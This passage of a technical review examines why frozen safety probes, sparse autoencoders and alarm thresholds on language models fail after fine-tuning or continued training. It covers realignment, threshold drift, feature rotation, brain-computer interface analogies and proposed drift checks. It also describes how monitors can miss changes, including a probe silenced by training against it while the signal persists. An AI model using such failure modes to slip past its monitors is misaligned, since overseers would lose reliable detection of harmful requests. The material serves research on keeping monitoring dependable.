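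*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which provides a partial check, also finds that quantisation does much less damage than fine-tuning. But in Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes trained on XSTest lost 8 to 10 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) after refusal training, whereas Duan's XSTest probes were the most stable of the four. The stability of refusal probes may therefore depend on the model or the training data.

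Because checking every monitor after every update takes a lot of work, Duan also tried to predict which ones would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. On unseen kinds of update, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the real changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. On an unseen language model, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64), but the predictor had little to learn from because the study included only two models.

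### Moved or erased?

A probe can become less accurate after a model update because the information has disappeared or because it has moved to another direction. Training a new probe on the updated model distinguishes the two. In 42 cells where Duan did this, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. For example, if an update had lowered a probe's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe that recovered 98% of the loss would reach about 0.948. In most of these cells, the model still represented the property, but the old probe was using the wrong direction.

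A new probe needs labelled examples. Realignment avoids this by translating the new activations back into the old coordinates:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and record the old state h and the new state h′ for each prompt, at the probe's layer.
2. Find the matrix A that best turns the new states into the old ones, for example by minimising the sum of ‖Ah′ − h‖² over all prompts.
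3. For each new input, multiply the updated model's state by A and apply the old probe to the result.

Duan does not specify a fitting method, so least squares is only one possibility for the second step.

In the earlier example, the monitor reads 2 instead of 4 because a feature's direction has turned by 60 degrees. If fine-tuning has rotated every state in this way, the best A rotates the states back, and the monitor reads 4 again.

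We can also see realignment as a change to the probe. If the old probe computes w · h, the realigned one computes w · (Ah′), which equals (Aᵀw) · h′, so the new direction is Aᵀw. If A is fitted by least squares, this is exactly the direction we would get by training a linear model to predict the old probe's scores from the new states. Realignment needs no human labels because the old probe's scores, including its mistakes, serve as the labels.

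The method requires the old model, or at least its stored activations, and matching layers in the two versions. It also assumes that a single linear map can undo the change for all relevant inputs. The alignment prompts have to cover those inputs. If none of the prompts is harmful, the fit has little information about directions that are active only for harmful requests. The map also cannot restore information that the new model has lost.

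Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using alignment prompts separate from the probe's data. The probe did not need repair in 105 cells, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of states made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on pairing the states correctly.

The definition of a repair is lenient. Realignment only has to recover half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The reported averages are much better than that, with the privacy probes returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. This is good evidence that most of the signal had moved, although a good realignment can hide other changes. The evidence covers only linear probes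 on two small models, and Duan did not investigate which directions moved.

### Large rotations with small losses

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found no relationship between how far fine-tuning rotates a direction and how much a probe's performance suffers. This preprint, also by a single author, covers four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each has two successors, a chat model and a "distilled" model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its larger model R1. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model to recognise unsafe requests in XSTest and applied it unchanged to both successors.

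The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. On kinds of prompts absent from the probes' training data, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of 2,474 prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053, so some probes did better on the successor than on the original.

The angle alone does not show whether a probe still works. Even at 35 degrees, the cosine is still 0.82, and in the distilled models the old probes kept more of the separation between the classes than the cosine predicts. AUC also depends on how much the classes overlap, not just on the distance between their averages. For example, if safe prompts score about 0 and unsafe ones about 4, with a spread of 0.5, halving the distance between the averages leaves almost no overlap.

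Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety and found that distillation rotated them by similar amounts, which suggests that it changed the representation broadly rather than targeting the safety direction. The result seems to conflict with Duan's benchmark, but both studies found small losses on XSTest, and Tsatsos did not test privacy probes, which were the most fragile. A stable AUC does not make these probes good monitors. In the second prompt set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

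### The threshold can fail when the ranking survives

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a deployed monitor compares each score with a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their mean, so that 1% of harmless prompts cause a false alarm. If an update raises every score by 1, harmful prompts included, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the threshold is now only 1.33 above the harmless mean, and 9% of harmless prompts cause a false alarm.

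Shire and Kim measured this effect in publicly released models in their November 2026 preprint, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept both unchanged when the model changed. The worst case was the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, where the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

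Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than raising false alarms. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, false alarms became much rarer, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe detected fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC changed by only 0.004. Duan's criteria, which depend on AUC, would not have detected this failure or any of the others that Shire and Kim found in their 18 main tests.

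False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. In the second group, mostly updates to chat models, false alarms doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. We cannot attribute this difference to the kind of update alone, because the two groups also used different data and prompt formats.

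Most of the errors came from changes in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. Shire and Kim used these two numbers to calculate the expected change in the false alarm rate. In the second group, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90% of 63 cells, and in 77% of the 22 cells where the rate had moved substantially. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it explains the failures but does not forecast them.

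To correct the false alarm rate, a developer can keep the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, run them through the new model, and choose the threshold again. In the first group, this brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) does the same after fine-tuning on a few examples, setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on harmless prompts. Changing the threshold does not improve how the probe ranks prompts, so a probe with a poor AUC still needs a new direction.

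Realignment did not reliably restore the threshold. With least squares and a penalty on large matrix entries, the false alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, although the AUC stayed high. The rate was off by that much in 13 of 27 tests when the map could only rotate the states.

One likely reason is that least-squares predictions vary less than the quantities they predict. Suppose the realigned scores explain 80% of the variance in the old ones. Their standard deviation is then about 0.89 times the original (√0.8), so a fixed threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean is now 2.60 above it. Harmless prompts would then cause an alarm 0.47% of the time instead of 1%. A rotation preserves the lengths of the states, which may explain why the rotation did better. Either way, a developer who realigns a probe should also reset its threshold.

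### Probes on a model still in training

The changes are larger if the model is still in its main phase of training. In the July 2026 preprint *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto froze probes that worked on a model and then continued training the model. Within 1,500 steps, the probes fell to near chance with all three random seeds. The preprint's training experiments use Pythia-160M and eight-layer transformers trained on artificial stories, so the speed may not be typical of larger models.

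The information was still present here too. Dingeto fully restored the probes' accuracy by fitting a matrix and a constant vector to about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations. The same method worked for six pairs of models trained from different random starts.

Dingeto restricted the map to find out what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it cannot undo an update that, for example, doubles only one entry of the state. Corrections that could make changes of this kind recovered nearly all of the accuracy when they acted on 16 to 64 dimensions, but almost none when they acted on one or four.

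The figure of one half comes from three pairs of models. Only one pair consists of a model and its own later checkpoint. In each of the other two, the models started from different random weights. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how much of the drift during training is rotation, but it does show that correcting the angle of a single direction may not be enough.

Dingeto also produced cases in which the information itself disappeared, a loss that realignment cannot repair. An additional training objective had made certain words easy to detect in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, where newly trained probes reached an AUC of at least 0.98. When Dingeto dropped the objective and continued ordinary language training, the AUC of new probes fell to about 0.84 after 250 steps and 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 for a model that never had the objective.

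A frozen probe fails in both situations, so a developer cannot tell from the failure alone whether to realign the probe or look for another signal. A probe that doesn't fire can also mislead. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model against a frozen probe can stop the probe from firing while a freshly trained one still separates the classes.

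### When the direction stays and its meaning changes

An update can also leave a direction in place but change what activates it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that chat training produces much of its effect this way. They use "feature drift" only for this kind of change, not for a change in the direction itself. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied the SAEs unchanged to the chat versions.

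The SAEs still worked fairly well. Their reconstruction error was 7% to 8% higher on conversations processed by the chat models than on ordinary text processed by the base models. Most of that increase came from the different text, and only 2% to 3% from the different model. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite training on only a quarter as much text. However, Tsatsos describes earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which a base model's SAE reconstructed the chat version's activations well for Mistral-7B but poorly for the first Gemma 2B model.

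The SAEs might transfer simply because chat training barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions of each model and selected the tokens whose two states had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was typically 13% to 17% of them. For these tokens they computed

explained ratio = average ‖h_chat − SAE(h_chat)‖² / average ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

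The denominator is the error of an identity baseline, which assumes that the chat model's state equals the base model's. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old dictionary described the chat model's states with less error than the baseline did.

Galichin and colleagues also divided the number of features active in both states by the number active in either. This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each state has 100 active features, so the two states shared between 18 and 67 features. They conclude that chat training recombines existing features. A useful control would be to disturb the base states at random by the same amount, because an SAE that keeps only the 100 strongest features may replace many of the weaker ones after any disturbance.

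Their stronger evidence comes from refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models that controls refusal. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues searched the base model's dictionary for the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests, first using the base model's activations and then the chat model's. Only five features were on both lists. They combined the features on each list to approximate the refusal direction and used each approximation to intervene on the chat model.

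| | 64 features chosen in the base model | 64 features chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the direction | about 70% | about 10% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | under 5% | about 50% |

Both lists come from the same dictionary, so it already had entries for the directions in the right-hand column before chat training. After chat training, these directions responded to harmful requests and could control refusal. Someone who labelled these features by what activated them in the base model would probably have missed their new role.

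But the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the researchers took the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's after a plain line break. The prompt format may therefore explain part of the difference between the lists. The approximation is also incomplete, since a cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest might consist of base features outside the top 64 or something the base model's dictionary does not contain.

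### A frozen SAE as a coordinate system

If we keep one SAE fixed, we can use its features as coordinates and measure how each of them changes as the model changes. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, define the mean drift of feature i as

d_i = average of |f_i(x; new model) − f_i(x; base model)|

Here f_i is the feature's activation, and the average is over all tokens in a set of texts x. Because of the absolute value, increases on some tokens cannot cancel decreases on others. If a feature's activations on four tokens change from 0, 2, 0, 2 to 2, 0, 2, 0, its average activation is still 1, but its mean drift is 2.

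Ning and colleagues used this measure during fine-tuning to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks. They penalised drift in the features they wanted to preserve and required the features relevant to the new task to change. In Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, this worked about as well as an existing SAE-based method, with roughly a third of the computation per step. Protecting individual weights instead constrained the features of other tasks almost as strongly as those of the protected task. At least in these two models, SAE features therefore allow more selective control over change than weights do.

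Mean drift can hide large changes on rare tokens, which is a serious weakness for monitoring. Suppose a feature that was always inactive now reaches 5 on the one token in a thousand that belongs to a harmful request. Its mean drift is 0.005. Another feature that changes by a meaningless 0.05 on every token has a mean drift ten times as large. A developer who ranks features by mean drift would check the second feature first, unless the test texts contain many harmful requests.

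A frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) cannot distinguish a feature that has moved from one that the model uses less, because its old encoder may register a lower activation in both cases. It can represent a new direction only as a mixture of old features plus a reconstruction error. For a known property, a probe trained on newly labelled activations from the updated model can distinguish a moved feature from a less-used one. For an unlabelled property, a new SAE or a crosscoder trained on both versions would first have to find the direction.

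## How a good dynamical model can hide feature drift

The decoder in a brain-computer interface has the same problem as a frozen probe. It translates signals from implanted electrodes into movements, and it becomes less accurate as the electrodes shift or nearby neurons die. Neuroscientists have used dynamical models to deal with this, and their results are the clearest example of a model that keeps fitting well while its inputs change.

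Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded about 100 neurons at a time in six monkeys that moved a handle toward one of several targets. Each monkey's recordings spanned three weeks to about two years, and the electrodes picked up different neurons over time. For each day, they reduced the activity of the motor cortex to its ten main directions and followed this ten-number state during each reach. They then aligned the days with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear maps that make two sets of trajectories as correlated as possible. In one monkey, trajectories from different days were 93% as similar as trajectories from the same day after alignment, compared with 38% without it.

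A decoder that used the aligned trajectories predicted hand velocity almost as well as one trained on the same day, even after two years. Decoders that used the recorded neurons directly got much worse. Alignment also helped classifiers use activity in a movement-planning area to predict which of eight targets a monkey was about to reach for. In one example, a classifier was right 73% of the time on the day it was trained, 54% on another day with alignment, and 23% on another day without it.

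Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*, made the dynamical model part of the decoder. Their method, NoMAD, trains a recurrent network on the first day to reproduce the recorded activity, and a decoder to predict movement from the network's states. On later days, NoMAD freezes both and retrains only the parts that connect the recurrent network to the electrodes, using no information about the monkey's movements. The table shows the median R², the share of the variance in force or velocity that each decoder explained. The "unchanged decoder" reads the recorded activity directly.

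| | Wrist force | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20 over 95 days | 12 over 38 days |
| NoMAD, same day | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| NoMAD, different days | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Unchanged decoder, less than 5 days apart | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Pairs of days on which the unchanged decoder did worse than predicting the average | 223 of 380 | 78 of 132 |

Alignment also works over longer periods and between animals. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, aligned recordings from two people who imagined reaching movements over 1,106 and 871 days. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* reports aligned dynamics in different monkeys, which have no neurons in common.

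None of this shows that the brain itself changed. Much of the turnover comes from the electrodes, and *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system* (Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues, 2022) reports stable activity in single neurons followed for several weeks in rats. CCA can't distinguish changes in the recording from changes in the brain because it compensates for any linear change in either, as Gallego and colleagues acknowledge. It did clearly worse when they distorted the data nonlinearly, so it can't align everything. Either way, the input to a decoder attached to particular electrodes changed, and this change wasn't visible in the aligned dynamics.

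We can record every unit in an artificial network, but a dynamical model can still miss a change in a feature because the feature is small, the affected inputs are rare, the coordinates are arbitrary, or refitting the model absorbs the change.

### Small features and rare inputs

Suppose a fitted model explains 99% of the variance in the next state, and a monitored feature carries 0.1% of that variance. The unexplained 1% is ten times the feature's share, so the model could ignore the feature and still score 99%. If the model used to predict the feature perfectly and now predicts only its average, the score drops from 0.990 to 0.989. If the feature reverses its sign and the model keeps predicting the old value, the score drops to 0.986. Someone who saw only these scores would probably conclude that the feature had not changed.

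This follows from arithmetic and holds for any model judged by its total error. How often it matters depends on how much variance the monitored features carry, which researchers rarely report. Kayal and Dashti's score of about 0.99 for the interior layers of Qwen2.5-3B could still hide drift in a feature that carries little variance.

Averaging over prompts can hide a change in a dynamical model's error, just as it hides a change in a feature's mean drift. Suppose ten of the 10,000 prompts in a test set are harmful, and an update changes how the network processes them, raising the fitted model's error on them from 1% to 50%. If all prompts count equally, the average error rises only from 1% to 1.05%. Two random samples of ordinary prompts could easily differ by more than that.

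Fitting one model per topic would help only if the rare inputs had their own group. The monkey experiments have the same limitation, because Gallego and colleagues analysed only successful trials of a single, well-practised task. They point out that a different movement would have different dynamics. Lampinen and colleagues observed an effect of this kind in a language model, where a probe still worked on general facts but reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. They tested a probe, not a dynamical model, but averaging over both kinds of question would have hidden much of the reversal in either case.

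### Arbitrary coordinates

In a simple example, a network's state has two entries. The first represents deception and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at every layer, and the second represents the topic and shrinks by a factor of 0.5. The state at each layer is multiplied by the diagonal matrix diag(0.9, 0.5) to give the state at the next. After an update, the two features swap places, and the matrix becomes diag(0.5, 0.9).

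The eigenvalues are the same as before, and the computation differs only in the order of the entries. But a frozen monitor that reads the first entry now measures the topic. If deception has strength 4 and the topic has strength 0, the monitor outputs 0 instead of 4.

We could notice this swap by comparing the two matrices entry by entry. But if both features had shrunk by a factor of 0.9, the matrix would be diag(0.9, 0.9) before and after, and the comparison would miss the swap. This problem may be common in residual networks, where small updates keep many eigenvalues close to 1.

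A real transformer also allows such changes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists rotation of the residual stream among the symmetries of a small transformer. We can rotate everything the layers write into the stream and adjust the weights that read from it to undo the rotation. This requires a normalisation that depends only on the length of the state, which we can arrange by moving its learned scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. The rotated network gives the same output as the original for every input, but a frozen probe can give completely different readings.

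Neither behavioural tests nor measures of the trajectories that depend only on lengths and angles could detect this rotation. The symmetry only shows that such a change is possible. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, and there is no obvious reason why it would rotate everything at once. In the fine-tuned models that Tsatsos studied, the direction for unsafe requests turned by at most 35 degrees.

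### Refitting absorbs the change

Researchers usually fit a new dynamical model to each version of a network. Suppose the old states follow h(l+1) = A h(l), and an update rotates the states at every layer by the same matrix Q, so that h′ = Qh. The new states then follow

h′(l+1) = Q A Q⁻¹ h′(l)

Refitting gives the matrix QAQ⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as A and predicts the new states exactly as well as A predicted the old ones. Only the eigenvectors change, so an analyst who compares only errors and eigenvalues would miss the change. Applying the old matrix A to the new states without refitting would usually give a larger error and reveal it.

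If we realign the new states by translating them back with Q⁻¹, the old matrix and the old probe both work again, and the evidence of drift is in the translation. In NoMAD, that evidence is in the retrained connections to the electrodes. NoMAD is meant to keep a prosthetic arm working for its user, but someone who wants to know whether a language model has changed has to examine the translation.

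A more flexible translation can hide more feature drift. CCA ignores scale, so a feature that shrinks to a tenth of its old strength can still correlate perfectly with its old values, even though a monitor with a fixed threshold stops detecting it. *DFORM* (2024) learns a nonlinear, invertible map between two systems, on the grounds that training does not keep models in a fixed coordinate system and can distort their variables nonlinearly. This is sensible for testing whether two models have equivalent dynamics, but it removes even more of the differences that could affect a probe.

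A translation can also hide a loss of information. Suppose the old model had separate features for harmful intent and the topic of weapons, and the new model keeps only the topic. If the two features had a correlation of 0.9 on the prompts used to fit the translation, least squares can predict harmful intent from the topic and explain 81% of its variance. The old probe seems to work again, but it now detects weapons. It would flag a question about medieval swords and miss a harmful request that doesn't involve weapons.

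NoMAD's training makes a related error possible. One of its two objectives compares the recurrent network's states on different days only by their averages and covariances. If two uncorrelated features have the same average and variance, swapping them doesn't change the result. The frozen recurrent network and the other objective, which requires the model to explain the recorded activity, can rule out some swaps. The decoded movements show that the alignment was mostly right, but Karpowicz and colleagues could check this only because they had measured the forces and velocities.

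### A rotation between two training checkpoints

McCann also measured how far the coordinates of a real language model move during training, using an SAE at layer 3 of Pythia-70m and the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The SAE had an explained variance of 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 on the other. The negative value means that its squared error was 1.86 times that of always predicting the average state. McCann then found the rotation that best mapped one checkpoint's states onto the other's for the same text. With this rotation, the same SAE had an explained variance of 0.73.

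McCann reports the size of the rotation as ‖R − I‖ = 16.81, where R is the rotation matrix, I is the identity matrix and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. We can convert this to an angle using ‖R − I‖² = 2d(1 − c), where d is the number of entries in the state and c is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version. With d = 512, c is about 0.72, or an angle of about 44 degrees. A random rotation gives about 90 degrees, which is close to what McCann found between Pythia models trained from different random starts.

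This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer of a very small model, and McCann calls it a single data point. The two checkpoints also span nearly all of training. In a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that McCann trained to check brackets, an SAE transferred between two later checkpoints still explained 90% to 95% of the variance without any rotation. In Pythia, the rotation did not fully restore the SAE's fit. It left 27% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9% on the SAE's own checkpoint.

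The experiment measured how well an SAE reconstructs states, not how well a dynamical model predicts them. It shows that the coordinates can change a lot and that one fitted map can hide most of this change from an overall score. By the algebra above, a refitted dynamical model would hide it too, but that argument requires the rotation to be the same at every layer. If the rotation differs between layers, a single matrix for the whole depth might fit worse.

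McCann's comparison of independently trained Pythia models provides better evidence that a good total score can hide changes in individual features. After rotation, an SAE from one model explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the others. But the correlation between a feature's activations on the same text in two models averaged only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So the SAE could rebuild the states well even though many of its features responded to different tokens in different models. We expect smaller differences between two versions of one model.

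A control in the bracket model suggests why this is possible. McCann generated random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states, and the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. The noise contained no features, so high explained variance may require little more than the right covariance.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. SAEs trained separately on different Pythia models had closely matching feature directions, with an average cosine above 0.9 at the middle layers. If a random rotation separated the models, even the best matches should have a cosine of only about 0.2. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. Until someone resolves this, the comparison of directions is weaker evidence than the reconstruction errors.

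### Comparing dynamics without comparing coordinates

Ignoring rotations can be an advantage. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to determine whether two networks compute in the same way even if their states look different. DSA uses DMD with delay coordinates to fit a matrix to each network. It then computes

d(A, B) = min ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

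where A and B are the two fitted matrices and the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. The distance is therefore zero whenever some rotation turns one system into the other. For diag(0.9, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 0.9), the C that swaps the two entries makes the matrices identical, so DSA finds no difference.

The researchers trained 240 recurrent networks with four architectures on a memory task that requires remembering the last value (1 or −1) on each of three channels. All the networks solve it with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, arranged like the corners of a cube. A standard comparison of the states' shapes separated the networks by architecture. DSA gave distances close to zero between networks, which is the right answer if the question is whether they share a mechanism.

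DSA also detected real differences in dynamics. The researchers built three kinds of noisy network whose average trajectories looked the same. One had two attractors, one had a line attractor and one had a single fixed point. DSA distinguished them almost perfectly, while the comparison of shapes did not. When the researchers gradually turned a line attractor into a ring, the DSA distance stayed near zero until the ring was almost closed and then jumped.

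These strengths become weaknesses when the monitor is frozen. The next table again uses the network with the matrix diag(0.9, 0.5) and a monitor that reads the first entry. It compares the DSA distance (without delay coordinates) with the distance when no rotation is allowed (C = I). The last column shows the monitor's reading when deception has strength 4.

| Change in the new version | DSA distance | Distance with C = I | Frozen reading |
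|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The two features swap entries | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| All states rotate by 60 degrees | 0 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Deception shrinks to a tenth of its strength | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Deception shrinks by 0.6 per layer instead of 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4 |

DSA detects only the change that doesn't affect the monitor, and misses all those that break it. Comparing the two matrices in fixed coordinates reveals the swap and the rotation, but not the weaker feature. That feature still shrinks by the same factor at every layer, so no comparison of the matrices can replace testing the readout itself.

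DSA can also lose a small feature before the comparison starts. In the memory task, Ostrow and colleagues first reduced each network's 50 units to ten dimensions because the other 40 contained almost no variance. That is reasonable for a mechanism that needs three dimensions, but a feature that matters to a monitor could lie in the dimensions they removed. They also suggest using DSA to align brain-computer interfaces from day to day, where the aim is again to find the right translation rather than to warn that one is needed.

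### What a drift check needs

A check for feature drift has to compare the old and new versions of the network before anyone refits or realigns anything. It needs a fixed set of reference inputs and the old network's stored states for them, at the layers and tokens that the monitor reads. The prompt format also has to stay the same, because differences in format could look like drift, as they may have when Galichin and colleagues compared base and chat models. The developer can then apply the old dynamical model and probe, both unchanged, to the new network's states for the same inputs.

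The error should be measured separately for each monitored direction. If w is such a direction, h′ is the new state and ĥ is the old dynamical model's prediction of it, a suitable score is

R²(w) = 1 − average (w · h′ − w · ĥ)² / variance of (w · h′)

R²(w) gives a separate score to a feature that carries only 0.1% of the total variance. If the model predicts only the feature's average, R²(w) is zero, even if the total score is 0.99. R²(w) still needs an identity baseline. It can also stay high when a different feature has moved into the direction w, if the old rule happens to predict that feature too.

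If the developer fits a realignment map M from the new states to the old ones, the simplest measure of its size is ‖M − I‖, but its effect on the monitored direction w matters more. The realigned probe reads the new states along Mᵀw, so the angle between w and Mᵀw shows how far the direction has turned, and the ratio of their lengths shows whether the feature has become weaker or stronger. Tsatsos's results suggest that a large angle is a reason to investigate but not proof of failure, since the probes in that study still worked after considerable rotation.

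The size of a map can also be meaningless in directions where the states hardly vary. At the input of McCann's bracket model, the rotation between checkpoints had a size of 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation. Yet the SAE explained at least 90% of the variance there without any rotation. This is probably because the vocabulary has only nine meaningful tokens, so the input states occupy few of the 64 dimensions and the fit can rotate the others almost arbitrarily. Fitting the map separately on two halves of the reference set and comparing the results would show some of this uncertainty.

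Even a direction that hasn't moved may have a new role. Galichin and colleagues found features that took part in refusal only after chat training. A developer can detect such a change with a causal test, by adding the same small push along w in both versions of the model and comparing the effects on a chosen behaviour, such as the probability of a refusal.

The test has to measure the intended effect, not just the amount of change. When McCann applied steering vectors from one Pythia model to others without modifying them, the vectors altered the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. The measure was a KL divergence, which is never negative, so it does not show whether the vectors still pushed toward the intended concept.

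The most direct check is to test the monitor on labelled examples of the rare inputs it is meant to catch, kept out of any realignment. The test set has to be fairly large, because a monitor that misses 10% of harmful prompts still has a 4% chance of catching all 30 in a set of 30. To rule out a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 300 examples with no misses. The developer also needs labelled harmless prompts, because Shire and Kim found large changes in false alarms that the AUC did not show.

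Of these checks, labelled examples have the strongest support, because Duan and Shire and Kim used them to test frozen probes on real model updates. The per-feature score and the angle of the realigned probe follow from the mathematics, but how well they would predict a monitor's failure is an open question. The claim that a dynamical model can fit well and still miss the drift combines algebra with observations from separate experiments. Kayal and Dashti fitted dynamical models, but not across an update, and McCann followed a model through training without fitting its dynamics.

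One experiment could do both. Researchers could fit a dynamical model and train probes on one version of a language model, update the language model, and measure the dynamical model's error with and without refitting. They could then compare these errors with the loss of accuracy in each frozen probe. Including an artificial update that rotates the residual stream and compensates in the weights would help, because the correct result is known in advance. The network's outputs and the refitted model's error should stay the same while the frozen probes fail.
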